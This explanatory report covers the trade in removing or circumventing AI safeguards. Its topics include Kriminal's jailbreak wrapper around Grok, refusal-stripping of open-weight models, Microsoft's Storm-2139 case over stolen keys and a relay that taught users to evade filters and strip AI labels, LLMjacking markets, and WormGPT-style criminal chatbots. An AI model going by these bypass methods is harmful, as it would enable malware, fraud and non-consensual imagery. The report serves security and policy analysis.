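# Third-party services that remove or circumvent AI safeguards, and how they can be monitored

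## What these services are and which safeguards they defeat

Companies that offer AI chatbots add safeguards, which are measures that keep people from misusing an AI system. They include refusals that a model learns in training, filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring of what the account holder does. A trade has developed among intermediaries, the people or firms that stand between an AI model and its user and remove the safeguards, weaken them, or hide the user from them. Some sell stolen or disguised access to well-known chatbots. Others alter models that anyone can download, and many of them share the results for free.

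In August 2026, someone whom a mainstream chatbot had refused to help write malicious software could find a service called Kriminal through an ordinary Google search. Its operators promised an AI that answers everything, with paid plans starting at $12.99 a month for about 200 messages. On a cybercrime network, they denied that their product was a jailbreak of another company's model (a jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards). But *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, reports that the code the site sends to visitors' browsers named its suppliers. xAI's model Grok produced most of the answers. Kriminal's software added the same instructions before each request, meant to make Grok disregard its limits, and returned the answer under Kriminal's name.

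The link to Grok is the best supported part of this, because the code and the tool's own answers about itself agree, as SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* points out. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude, but does not show how Kriminal got access to it. The service used other ordinary companies too: OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models; a web search supplier; Google Cloud, as host; and a cryptocurrency payment service that did not check customers' identities. All of these are upstream providers, companies whose model, cloud or other service the intermediary depends on.

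### Where safeguards sit, and which survive publication

A provider can add safeguards through the model's training, filters around the model, and control of customers' accounts. Developers teach refusals by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. Developers also attack their own models with jailbreaks and train on the results, which makes attacks harder but does not end them. One public effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

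Filters are separate programs that screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. They can stop what the model's training let through, but they require extra computing, and skilled attackers get past them too. Account controls work over a longer period. The provider can require an identity check, log use, look for patterns and close accounts. This helps when users split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent, which refusals and filters are poorly placed to catch, although monitoring doesn't always catch it either.

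All of this presumes that the model stays on the provider's machines. With a closed model it does: customers can use the model only through its provider's service. Claude and the models behind ChatGPT are closed. An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes as files, which anyone with enough computing power can run and change. (The weights are the numbers that training has set and that determine the model's answers.)

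Publishing a model's weights weakens some safeguards more than others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a developer can release filters alongside the weights, but users can trivially disable them. Identity checks and central monitoring are also lost, because people who run the model on their own computers have no account with the developer. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so an unaltered copy still refuses, but they can be undone cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that reversed the safety training of one of Meta's large Llama models for under $200 of computing, and another that found refusals weakened even after fine-tuning on harmless data. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope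 to make the work onerous.

The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are published. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

Removing dangerous material from the training data may be a more durable safeguard, because the model never acquires the knowledge that a refusal would otherwise have to guard. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also one on gpt-oss in which it did not work.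 Filtering seems to have little effect on simple dispositions such as the readiness to refuse.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from some closed models. Some providers let customers fine-tune a copy that stays on the provider's machines, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections this way. But the provider can still inspect the training data, monitor what the customer does next and delete the copy.

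People who use open-weight models can still be supervised. The largest models need more computing power than most private people own, so many users go to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells the output. The provider can add filters and account checks to an open-weight model or leave them off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* observes that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, can guard its own hosted service but not copies that others run. GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to remove. When SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with dangerous uses, it refused none of them.

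Even with such models available, people still pay for ways around the safeguards of closed models, partly because the closed models are better. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

### What the intermediaries supply

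Intermediaries are easiest to sort by what the customer receives, because this determines which safeguard has failed and who could still intervene.

A customer who buys stolen access gets someone else's account or API key, the code a provider uses to identify a customer's software and bill for its use. The security company Sophos has seen brokers in the criminal underground advertise keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, although the advertisements don't show whether a given key is stolen. Stolen access defeats the provider's account controls, because the provider attributes the buyer's activity to someone else, but the model still refuses the same requests.

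Proxy resellers open the same gap through disguised access. They sell use of a closed model through accounts they control, which hides the real user. For example, Poison Claude advertised discounted access to Anthropic's models and attributed the discount to free credits that cloud companies give new customers. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the service's operator can see every prompt.

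A wrapper is a product that has its own name but passes its customers' requests to someone else's model. Many lawful products do this. Criminal wrappers such as Kriminal add a jailbreak, which must get past the model's refusals and the provider's filters on every request. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes the criminal market at the end of 2025 as consolidating around resold jailbreaks.

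Sellers and hobbyists who work with open weights depend much less on a provider continuing to tolerate them. A stripped model is an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Abliteration methods suppress the internal activity that goes with refusing, while other methods retrain the model to comply. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues at 10a Labs (2026) traced how such models reach users and found two largely separate groups, producers who remove the refusals and redistributors who compress the resulting models to fit on consumer hardware. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed.

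Some customers want a model fine-tuned to order. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned a version of a Mistral model from the maker of Dolphin, a popular family of models with safeguards removed, and now sells access to it. The sellers of Luciferus, a criminal service, offered to train a private model on the buyer's own data for a negotiated price. It is not known whether anyone has bought one.

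Finally, some tools let users strip safeguards from a model themselves. Garcia and colleagues write that this required a working knowledge of the model's internals until November 2025, when a free program reduced the job to a single command. Within months, that program accounted for over half of new stripped models. Its author never handles the finished models and may never learn who made them.

| What the customer receives | Safeguards defeated | Upstream providers still needed |
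|---|---|---|
| Stolen access | Control of accounts; refusals and filters stay in force | The closed model's provider, or a cloud company that offers the model |
| Disguised access | Control of accounts, because the provider deals only with the reseller | The same, plus a way to take payment |
| Wrapper with a jailbreak | Refusals and filters, for as long as the jailbreak works; control of accounts | One or more model providers, a web host, a payment service, sometimes a routing company |
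| Stripped model | Refusals; the developer's filters and account checks do not reach the copy | A site that hosts the files; an inference provider if the model is too large for the user's machine |
| Model fine-tuned to order | Refusals, and the training may add new abilities | An open-weight model to start from, computing power for training, usually a host |
| Tool for doing it oneself | Refusals, which the user removes | An open-weight model, a site that hosts the tool, the user's own or rented computers |

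These types overlap in practice. Venice.ai sells access to mainstream closed models alongside models stripped of safeguards, and someone who buys stolen access can also use their own jailbreak.

The seller's description is a poor guide to the type of service. In 2025 the name WormGPT covered both a wrapper around Grok and a product built on a Mistral model, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. The sellers of Luciferus claim to have their own model, but researchers at Sophos think, with low confidence, that it runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that Luciferus's cheapest plan returned source code when the researchers asked for malware, though they did not run the code. Darknet sellers have also begun selling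 ordinary models, with their safeguards intact, as special hacking AI at a mark-up, according to *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti.

The line between these services and legitimate developers is also blurred. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a "downstream developer", their term for anyone who modifies another party's model, can increase risk without meaning to. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a model for hospital notes may weaken its refusals without noticing. The product then resembles one whose safeguards were partly removed on purpose, but the firm is not selling it for that reason.

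### Who the customers are

Anyone who buys from an intermediary relies on someone whose work they cannot see. Economists call the party that relies on another to act for it the principal, and the other party the agent. A car owner who pays a garage for a new part is a principal, and has to trust that the mechanic, the agent, fitted it. Kriminal's subscribers likewise trust its operators to use the advertised model and keep requests private. xAI is also a principal insofar as it relies on its business customers to follow its terms when they pass on Grok's answers.

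Security companies write most about criminal customers, and observers disagree about which models these customers prefer. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) reports that hackers are still more likely to use mainstream models such as Claude. ReliaQuest, a security vendor, sees the more lasting preference shifting to open-weight models with their safeguards removed, which run privately and do not depend on a provider's permission. Both may be right, since ReliaQuest also finds that criminals return to the leading closed models when they want higher-quality output. Evidence from forum discussions cannot establish how often criminals use each kind.

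Security researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers and get the same refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently in SaferAI's hacking test that the group could not finish it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count defenders among those who benefit from open weights, because they can adapt a model and run it on their own machines while they respond to an attack. Defenders may use a model with its safeguards removed simply because it does work that other models refuse.

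Other customers accept the safeguards but live where the chatbots are unavailable. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer theirs in China or Russia, so a programmer there who wants one for ordinary work has to use someone else's account. Many adults also dislike being refused, whether they write erotic fiction, want to discuss a lawful but sensitive subject, or resent being lectured by a chatbot.

Garcia and colleagues provide the closest thing to a census, though it covers software rather than people. They examined 1,643 public software projects that use models with their safeguards removed. General chatbots made up 37%, security tools 16% and document processing another 16%; 92 projects were for sexual role-play or stories. They classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning the software could be used for legitimate or malicious purposes. An AI model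 did the sorting and no human checked it, so the one-quarter figure is rough. Even where the purpose is dubious, the buyer may have broken only a company's rules. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, a researcher at the monitoring group Open Measures says that violating a provider's policy can be legal, and that the thin line between such violations and crime makes criminals harder to track.

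### One modification, many users

People have defeated safeguards on their own since the first chatbots, but finding a jailbreak takes some skill and patience, and they have to start again when the provider fixes the weakness. An intermediary does that work once and sells the result to many customers. Every Kriminal subscriber, for example, used the same block of instructions. The operators claimed more than 2,300 subscribers, but that number is unverified. When a fix breaks the jailbreak, only one person has to find a new one, and the customers may not notice.

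Open-weight models spread further because each copy can itself be copied. Tse and colleagues warn that once one person has fine-tuned a model for harmful use, others can pass it on, so one act of tampering may serve many people. After Venice.ai commissioned its model, community redistributors published 73 repackaged versions. Specialisation also helps jailbreaks spread. Open Measures describes jailbreakers who attract newcomers on the message board 4chan, develop techniques together on Discord, and sell on Telegram, so the person who finds a weakness need not be the one who sells it.

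A service that rents its model can lose access for all its customers at once. If xAI closes Kriminal's account, every subscriber loses Grok, at least until the operators open another. A stripped model doesn't depend on such an account, so once customers have the files, neither the original developer nor the person who removed its refusals can withdraw them.

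## Stolen access for sale: Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules forbid. Thieves had stolen the keys from customers that included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 was selling the use of them. Microsoft sued, and its court papers describe the trade in stolen access to a closed model in unusual detail, though they give only Microsoft's side.

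### From stolen key to finished image

The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) leaves open exactly how the group got all the keys, but Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes members scraping credentials, or collecting them automatically, from public sources. Programmers sometimes accidentally leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run software that searches for them. Some keys may have come from elsewhere, because Microsoft also found evidence that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in data from security breaches.

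The group's software let people who could not program use the keys. One tool gave users a simple screen for describing the image they wanted. The other, a relay server, forwarded each request to Microsoft so that it appeared to come from the paying customer, then sent the picture back to the user.

Users with only stolen access would still have faced Microsoft's filters and a program that rewrites risky descriptions before the model receives them. Microsoft alleges that the image tool tried to prevent this rewriting and told users when a filter had blocked a request. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* explains that users could use this feedback to learn which phrases the filters caught and find wording that got past them. The software could also remove the hidden label that marks a picture as made by AI.

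Users made thousands of harmful images this way, among them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The website of NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, hosts slides on the case that also list children among the people in the abusive images. Microsoft reported images and prompts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Microsoft's monitoring relies on the account holder being in control of the account. The company keeps requests for up to 30 days and looks for patterns of abuse. When its staff confirm a problem, they usually email the customer to ask for an explanation, but a customer whose key had been stolen would have been unable to give one. According to Microsoft, cancelling and replacing the stolen keys ended the known abuse by about September 2024, three months before the lawsuit. There were 379 of these keys, according to NCSL's slides.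 Microsoft expected the group to start again as soon as it had new ones.

### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft sorts the members of Storm-2139 into three roles. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted the tools and offered them to customers, often at several levels of service and price, with detailed instructions for making forbidden images. Users made the images.

The providers' gain is the clearest, since they charged for a service while the owners of the stolen keys paid for its use. Microsoft does not estimate how much the providers earned. Someone who later wrote to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but the number is unverified and that person was trying to incriminate the operators.

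Most of the users Microsoft sued wanted images that the service would have refused to make for a legitimate customer. Three others, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. They apparently used the relay just to get a good image generator without paying Microsoft for it.

What the creators gained is less clear. Microsoft links the relay's code to a person in Illinois but does not list that person among those who sold the group's services. Someone who writes and publishes such a tool may earn nothing. The roles also overlap. Microsoft published a chart that shows the defendant in Iran as a provider, but says in its complaint that he controlled the source code of the image tool, which would make him a creator too.

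### The lawsuit

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten "John Does" in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. US courts use that name for defendants whom the plaintiff cannot yet identify. The complaint was secret at first, so the group had no warning. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which holds while a case is pending. These orders allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the operation relied on. The court made the papers public in January 2025.

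Most of the defendants seem to live outside the United States, so Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia should hear the case. It pointed out that the organisations that run the .org and .net address systems are in Reston, Virginia, and that the group's images passed through a rented Amazon computer in the state. In case these links were too thin, Microsoft also relied on a federal rule that lets a court count a foreigner's dealings with the whole country. Suing in Virginia is also useful because the court can do little to a programmer in Iran but can give orders to the organisations that keep his web address working.

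The seizure produced evidence of the defendants' identities. On February 27, 2025, Microsoft asked to amend its complaint and named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because publicity might interfere with a criminal investigation. For the same reason, it dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to sue again.

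### What each legal claim requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. Microsoft has to show that the defendants deliberately accessed its computers without authorisation, and that this caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. It can easily reach that figure by counting months of work by its staff and lawyers. Authorisation should not be a serious obstacle either. In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people entitled to use a system do not break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But Revision Legal's *No DMCA Violation Where Key Was Not an Effective Security Control* notes that the claim is stronger against someone who used credentials they were never authorised to use, as Microsoft alleges here.

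The claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act are less conventional. Congress passed the law in 1998 to protect digital locks on copyrighted works. It forbids bypassing a lock that controls access to such a work, and separately forbids supplying tools made mainly for that purpose. The copyrighted work here is Microsoft's own software, including the software that runs the filters. Microsoft describes the keys and the filters as two locks, and asks for between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of the two counts.

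Past rulings count against the argument about keys. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a company had used someone else's valid password to enter a competitor's database. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Court Finds That DMCA Does Not Prevent Database Downloading* reports that the judge dismissed the section 1201 claim, because using a genuine password does not bypass the access control, but allowed the hacking claim to continue. Tushnet (2005), in *Using correct password doesn't violate DMCA*, describes a second court that agreed, even though nobody was shown to have leaked the password. A stolen API key closely resembles a stolen password. But plaintiffs have contested this reasoning. Loeb & Loeb's *Actuate Corp. v. International Business Machines* (2010) describes a software company that sued under section 1201 after IBM posted one of its licence keys online, where anyone could use it to install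 the software without limit.

Microsoft can reply that the defendants did more than enter a valid key, since they also disguised their requests and got round the filters. A recent ruling gives this some support. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a court allowed Reddit's section 1201 claims about access controls to proceed against a company that had allegedly circumvented the system protecting Google's search results. The court dismissed other claims, including one about technology that enables copying. But Google's system controlled access to the material that SerpApi's customers wanted, whereas Storm-2139's users wanted new pictures, and Microsoft's filter software was only an obstacle to getting them. A judge might well decide that a filter on a model's output does not control access to a copyrighted work.

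Section 1201 lets Microsoft sue toolmakers who never entered its computers, such as Yuen. Microsoft alleges that he adapted the relay to work with Google's cloud, using what appear to be stolen Google credentials. It accuses him of supplying circumvention tools and of racketeering, but not of hacking Microsoft. He lives in Hong Kong, which may complicate the case. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* discusses a dispute over whether the law applies to Chinese companies that allegedly took cracked software from foreign servers.

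The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, covers names and marks that are likely to mislead people about where a product comes from or who approves of it. The Azure service attaches a hidden label with Microsoft's name to every image, so the abusive images carried that name too. This looks like one of the weaker claims, because Microsoft's own service attached the label and the label accurately identified the technology that made the picture. Microsoft therefore has to argue that people would think it had approved the image, or that the association damaged a famous name. It can't make either argument about images from which a user had removed the label.

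Congress wrote the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO, for organised crime. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendants ran an enterprise through a pattern of crimes listed in the statute. Microsoft alleges that the group committed wire fraud by deceiving it about who was sending the requests and spending other people's money, and access device fraud by using and trading stolen credentials. If Microsoft wins, it can recover three times its losses plus its lawyers' fees. RICO is also useful against groups that divide their work, since it treats people who did different jobs as parts of one enterprise. Microsoft has since used the law more ambitiously. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a June 2026 case in which the company pursued the people behind two separate malicious programs as a single conspiracy, because the programs relied on the same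 infrastructure.

The remaining claims come from Virginia law. Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's movable property, here by using Microsoft's computers without permission and burdening them. Tortious interference requires that the defendant knew about a valid contract and deliberately disrupted it, causing damage. Microsoft bases this claim on its contracts with the customers whose prepaid use the group consumed.

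Microsoft could have brought nearly all of these claims even if the users had made only harmless images. The people shown in the images, who suffered most, are not parties to the case.

### If the seller had not stolen the accounts

Much of the complaint depends on theft, but other intermediaries do not need to steal access. Some could open accounts under false names, and a later Microsoft case suggests that this can be nearly as risky for a seller as using stolen accounts. Fox Tempest was a criminal service that helped its customers pass off malicious software as legitimate. According to Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*, its operators used shell companies and forged identity documents to open more than 580 business accounts with Microsoft, then sold the certificates that these accounts could issue. In May 2026 a federal court in New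 York found Microsoft likely to succeed on its hacking, racketeering, trademark and state-law claims. The ruling was preliminary, and the case did not involve an AI model.

A seller who signed up honestly and then broke the rules would be harder to sue for hacking under *Van Buren*, because the seller was entitled to use the account. Microsoft could instead sue for breach of contract, since its customer agreement forbids customers to rent out the service or work around its technical limits. The Storm-2139 complaint contains no contract claim, presumably because people who use a stolen key have not agreed to a contract.

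The table shows how each claim would probably fare. Apart from the Fox Tempest ruling, it is based on what the laws require, because no court has decided these questions for an AI intermediary.

| Claim | The seller paid for the accounts | The seller ran an open-weight model on their own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Good if the seller lied to open the accounts, doubtful if they only broke the terms | Fails, because nobody enters the developer's computers |
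| Section 1201 | The argument about keys fails; the argument about filters remains | Probably fails, because the developer gave out the files and removing refusals opens no lock |
| Lanham Act | Unchanged, if the images still carry the provider's name | Works only if the seller misuses the developer's name |
| Racketeering law | Needs deception, such as a forged identity or stolen bank card | Needs some other crime on the statute's list |
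| Trespass to chattels | Good if the seller got permission by fraud | Fails |
| Tortious interference | Fails in this form, because no other customer has lost anything | Fails |

Model developers therefore have little to sue over when someone sells a model with its safeguards removed, unless the seller has broken the model's licence. The images such a model produces could be just as harmful, but any case over them would have to come from the people depicted or from prosecutors, under laws about the images themselves.

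### Each defendant as the agent of the others

Microsoft also alleges that each defendant was the agent of all the others, and acted within that role and with their consent. American lawyers often include such an allegation as a matter of routine, but it has a purpose, because a principal is legally responsible for what an agent does on the principal's behalf. If the allegation held, a person who ran a relay in Vietnam would be liable for every picture that a user in another country made with it.

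The facts in the complaint do not support this claim of agency very well. Legal agency is narrower than the economists' idea of one person relying on another, because the agent has to act for the principal and accept the principal's control. Nothing in the complaint shows a provider telling users which images to make, or users telling a provider how to run the relay. Yuen was adapting the software for a different company's cloud. The only tie Microsoft alleges among the defendants before the scheme is that at least two were known associates. Agency is plausible for some pairs, such as a relay's operator and an assistant who looked after its website, but it is hardly plausible that every defendant was an agent of all the others.

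Microsoft may not need to prove that some defendants controlled others. The complaint also alleges that the defendants helped one another and conspired together, and a conspiracy requires an agreement to pursue a common aim. That theory fits the people who built and ran the relays better than it fits the users, particularly the three who made no forbidden images, because buying from a seller does not by itself make someone a partner in the business.

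### What happened after the seizure

After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group turned on one another and began guessing in its online channels which of them were the John Does. Microsoft published screenshots of the messages. One participant mocked Yadegarnia for leaking his own first name on sites where programmers share code, and another posted a link to a professional profile. Others published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

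Some suspected members then wrote to those lawyers to blame each other. One email of January 11 accused the man behind the alias "Drago", whom Microsoft later identified as Krysiak, of using and selling Azure access. Another named several people, described a chat server where keys were for sale, accused the relay operators of lying about donations, and suggested that Microsoft consider restraining orders.

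Microsoft calls this proof of a powerful deterrent. The messages show that seizing one website made the members afraid of each other as well as of Microsoft, and gave the company leads with little effort, but not that anyone left the trade. Some of the informants may have been competitors who wanted a rival shut down, so their accusations should be treated as cautiously as Microsoft's.

In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members of Storm-2139 to prosecutors in the United States and abroad, but there seems to have been no public progress since. Microsoft's list of past operations, which runs to June 2026, includes the court order and the seizure of domains in this case but no judgment, arrest or charge. The list does include such results for other cases, such as arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 and prison sentences in Egypt in February 2026 for sellers of tools that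 steal passwords. Microsoft would probably have listed any similar result for Storm-2139, although a sealed criminal case would not appear there.

The legal arguments may never be tested if the civil case ends, as others have, in a default judgment, which a court can give when defendants do not respond. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) closed an earlier Microsoft suit against two unnamed defendants with a default judgment and a permanent injunction. Such a judgment is enough to keep control of a website, but no defendant is in court to argue that a stolen key is only a password or that a filter does not count as a lock.

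### Later markets in stolen AI access

Storm-2139 was an early example of a larger trade. The security company Sysdig calls it LLMjacking, after the large language models that power chatbots, and dates its emergence to May 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that the requests it observed in such attacks rose tenfold during July 2024, the month Microsoft noticed its own problem. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026), also of Sysdig, reports that the thieves came to use relays to pool many stolen accounts and hide the keys from buyers, targeted the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release, and began enabling models that the victims had never turned on.

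*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report from the company Pillar Security, gives the most detailed description of a later market. For 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, the company's researchers ran a decoy that looked like a badly protected AI system, and they recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or roughly 900 a day. They traced some of these to a marketplace that offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below the normal price. The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

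In this operation, different systems handled different stages of the theft itself. Automated scanners searched the internet for AI systems that answered anyone who contacted them. Typically two to eight hours later, computers tied to the marketplace tested these systems to check which models they offered and how well the models answered. The marketplace then sold the access. Pillar attributes the operation to one person, who uses the alias "Hecker", partly because the name appeared on the site's administration page.

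Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to three separate groups, and the sessions were attacks on a decoy rather than sales, so the number does not measure this marketplace's business. By late January, about 60% of the traffic came from an operation that was exploring ways into companies' internal systems and had no confirmed link to the marketplace. The marketplace's earnings and number of customers are unknown. Morin's article describes the same findings but draws on Pillar's research, so it does not confirm them independently. Both companies sell protection against such attacks.

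At least some of the access sold on the marketplace also differed from what Storm-2139 sold. The targets were mainly systems that organisations ran on their own machines without a password. Many such systems run open-weight models, although a company's unprotected chatbot may pass requests on to a closed model. When the model runs on the victim's own machine, there is no provider like Microsoft to watch for abuse or cancel a key. The victim has to notice the extra use, and may learn of it only from an unexpected bill. Prevention is simpler. Pillar's researchers think that requiring a login would stop opportunistic theft of this kind.

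The marketplace's main appeal was presumably its price. Storm-2139 offered help with getting past filters, but a discount also attracts people who have no interest in forbidden content. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes attackers who use stolen computing power to build their own AI hacking tools instead of selling access.

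## Chatbots sold to criminals: from WormGPT to Kriminal and Luciferus

Someone who buys a stolen key still has to deal with the model's refusals. Since 2023, other sellers have offered criminals chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing. WormGPT, the best known of the early ones, cost €109 a month. Its seller promised that it would write malicious software and phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Trend Micro dates the launch to March 2023, but *Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) dates it to July. After a few months the seller announced that the project was closing and blamed media pressure.

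### The market in 2023

Lin and colleagues at Indiana University carried out the first systematic study of this market. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for terms related to large language models and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. They used GPT-4 for a first sort and checked the rest by hand. Only 25 listings advertised criminal chatbots, for 14 different services. But the number of these listings grew quickly, from two to 12 in July and August 2023.

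The researchers managed to try nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. One seller became suspicious when they asked what the product could do and refused to deal with them. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT but never received access. Other buyers complained on underground forums that WormGPT had cheated them in the same way.

WormGPT is the only service whose revenue Lin and colleagues could trace, because it used two dedicated cryptocurrency addresses and payments to such addresses are public. Between July 20 and September 12, 2023, it received 84 payments totaling $28,325. The researchers say the amounts fit the seller's prices, but the 27 Bitcoin payments averaged about $990 and the 57 Ether payments about $27, when a month's subscription cost €109. Some of the money probably came from people who received nothing in return.

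None of the nine services seems to have had a model of its own. The researchers identified the suppliers from source code and network traffic, and in three cases with a program that recognises a model by its answers. Three services used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Another three used older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. One ran on a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed, and the remaining two relied on jailbreaks. When OpenAI retired the Davinci models in January 2024, the three services that used them stopped working. By March, only four of the nine still worked.

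To measure quality, the researchers gave each service the same 31 malicious requests three times. Depending on the service, between 5% and 67% of the requests for code produced code that compiled. Higher prices did not mean better results. BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, scored 22%, while Evil-GPT, which cost $10, scored 57%. The services also produced 50 programs meant to attack two known flaws in a piece of open-source software. Of these, 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. Some of the services' code did succeed against a training site whose programs are deliberately easy to attack.

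The phishing messages were also poor. In a survey of 83 American adults, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, but only 69% of those criminals had written before GPT-3.5 existed. For fake websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Lin and colleagues also looked for the services' output among real attacks and found no match, though they had only 71 recent phishing emails to compare.

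Free versions may have reached more people than the paid ones. The researchers found 198 of them on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on another company's model. Those on FlowGPT had been used about 10,600 times on average, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular harmless chatbots on the same site. These numbers need some caution, because the researchers counted any chatbot that gave one usable answer in three tries, and FlowGPT's usage figures don't include what people asked. The researchers reported the chatbots to both sites in late 2023, but 70% of those on Poe and 86% on FlowGPT were still available the following March.

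All of this describes the early market. Sellers can now rent or download models much better than GPT-3.5, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current products. Sellers continued to depend on other people's models after that early period.

### WormGPT's imitators

As the WormGPT name became famous, other sellers adopted it. Trend Micro found several Telegram channels and chatbots using it in 2025, and thinks almost none are connected to the original. One sought investors for a new model on its website, where it claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors. Trend Micro was still checking that figure.

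Xanthorox, a service priced at $300 a month, claimed to run an uncensored model on its operator's own machines. That would have helped criminals, because no outside company could have read their requests or cut off the service. Trend Micro's analysis suggests that Xanthorox instead sent requests to one or more mainstream models, including Google's, through a route that hid their destination.

Trend Micro found no criminal group that had trained a competitive model from scratch. Cost is the main reason, since training one takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and rare expertise. A seller can instead pay a few cents a request to use a model that someone else trained. Sellers can also claim to own a model without spending anything, and few customers can check whether they do.

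### Kriminal

Kriminal, which ThreatDown analyzed in August 2026, makes the same claim and also rents its models. Its website looks like a software startup's, with a status page, a list of recent improvements and a polished checkout that takes cryptocurrency. Besides chat, it sells dossiers compiled from public information about a person for 55 to 90 cents each, and traces cryptocurrency payments for 12 cents each. Customers can also connect the service to ordinary programming tools.

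There is a free plan and four paid ones. The prices and message limits below come from ThreatDown, and the features from SecureWorld.

| Plan | Price per month | Messages (approximate) | Price per message | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12.99 | 200 | 6.5 cents | A second conversation mode |
| Operative | $34.99 | 600 | 5.8 cents | Web search, role-play and code |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | 1,200 | 5.0 cents | Image generation |
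| Ghost | $99.00 | 1,800 | 5.5 cents | Four specialised personas |

The most expensive plan costs more per message than the one below it, but it adds personas for tasks such as tracing money or inventing identities. Customers can also pay by the message, at 10 cents for Grok or 15 cents for what Kriminal presents as Claude.

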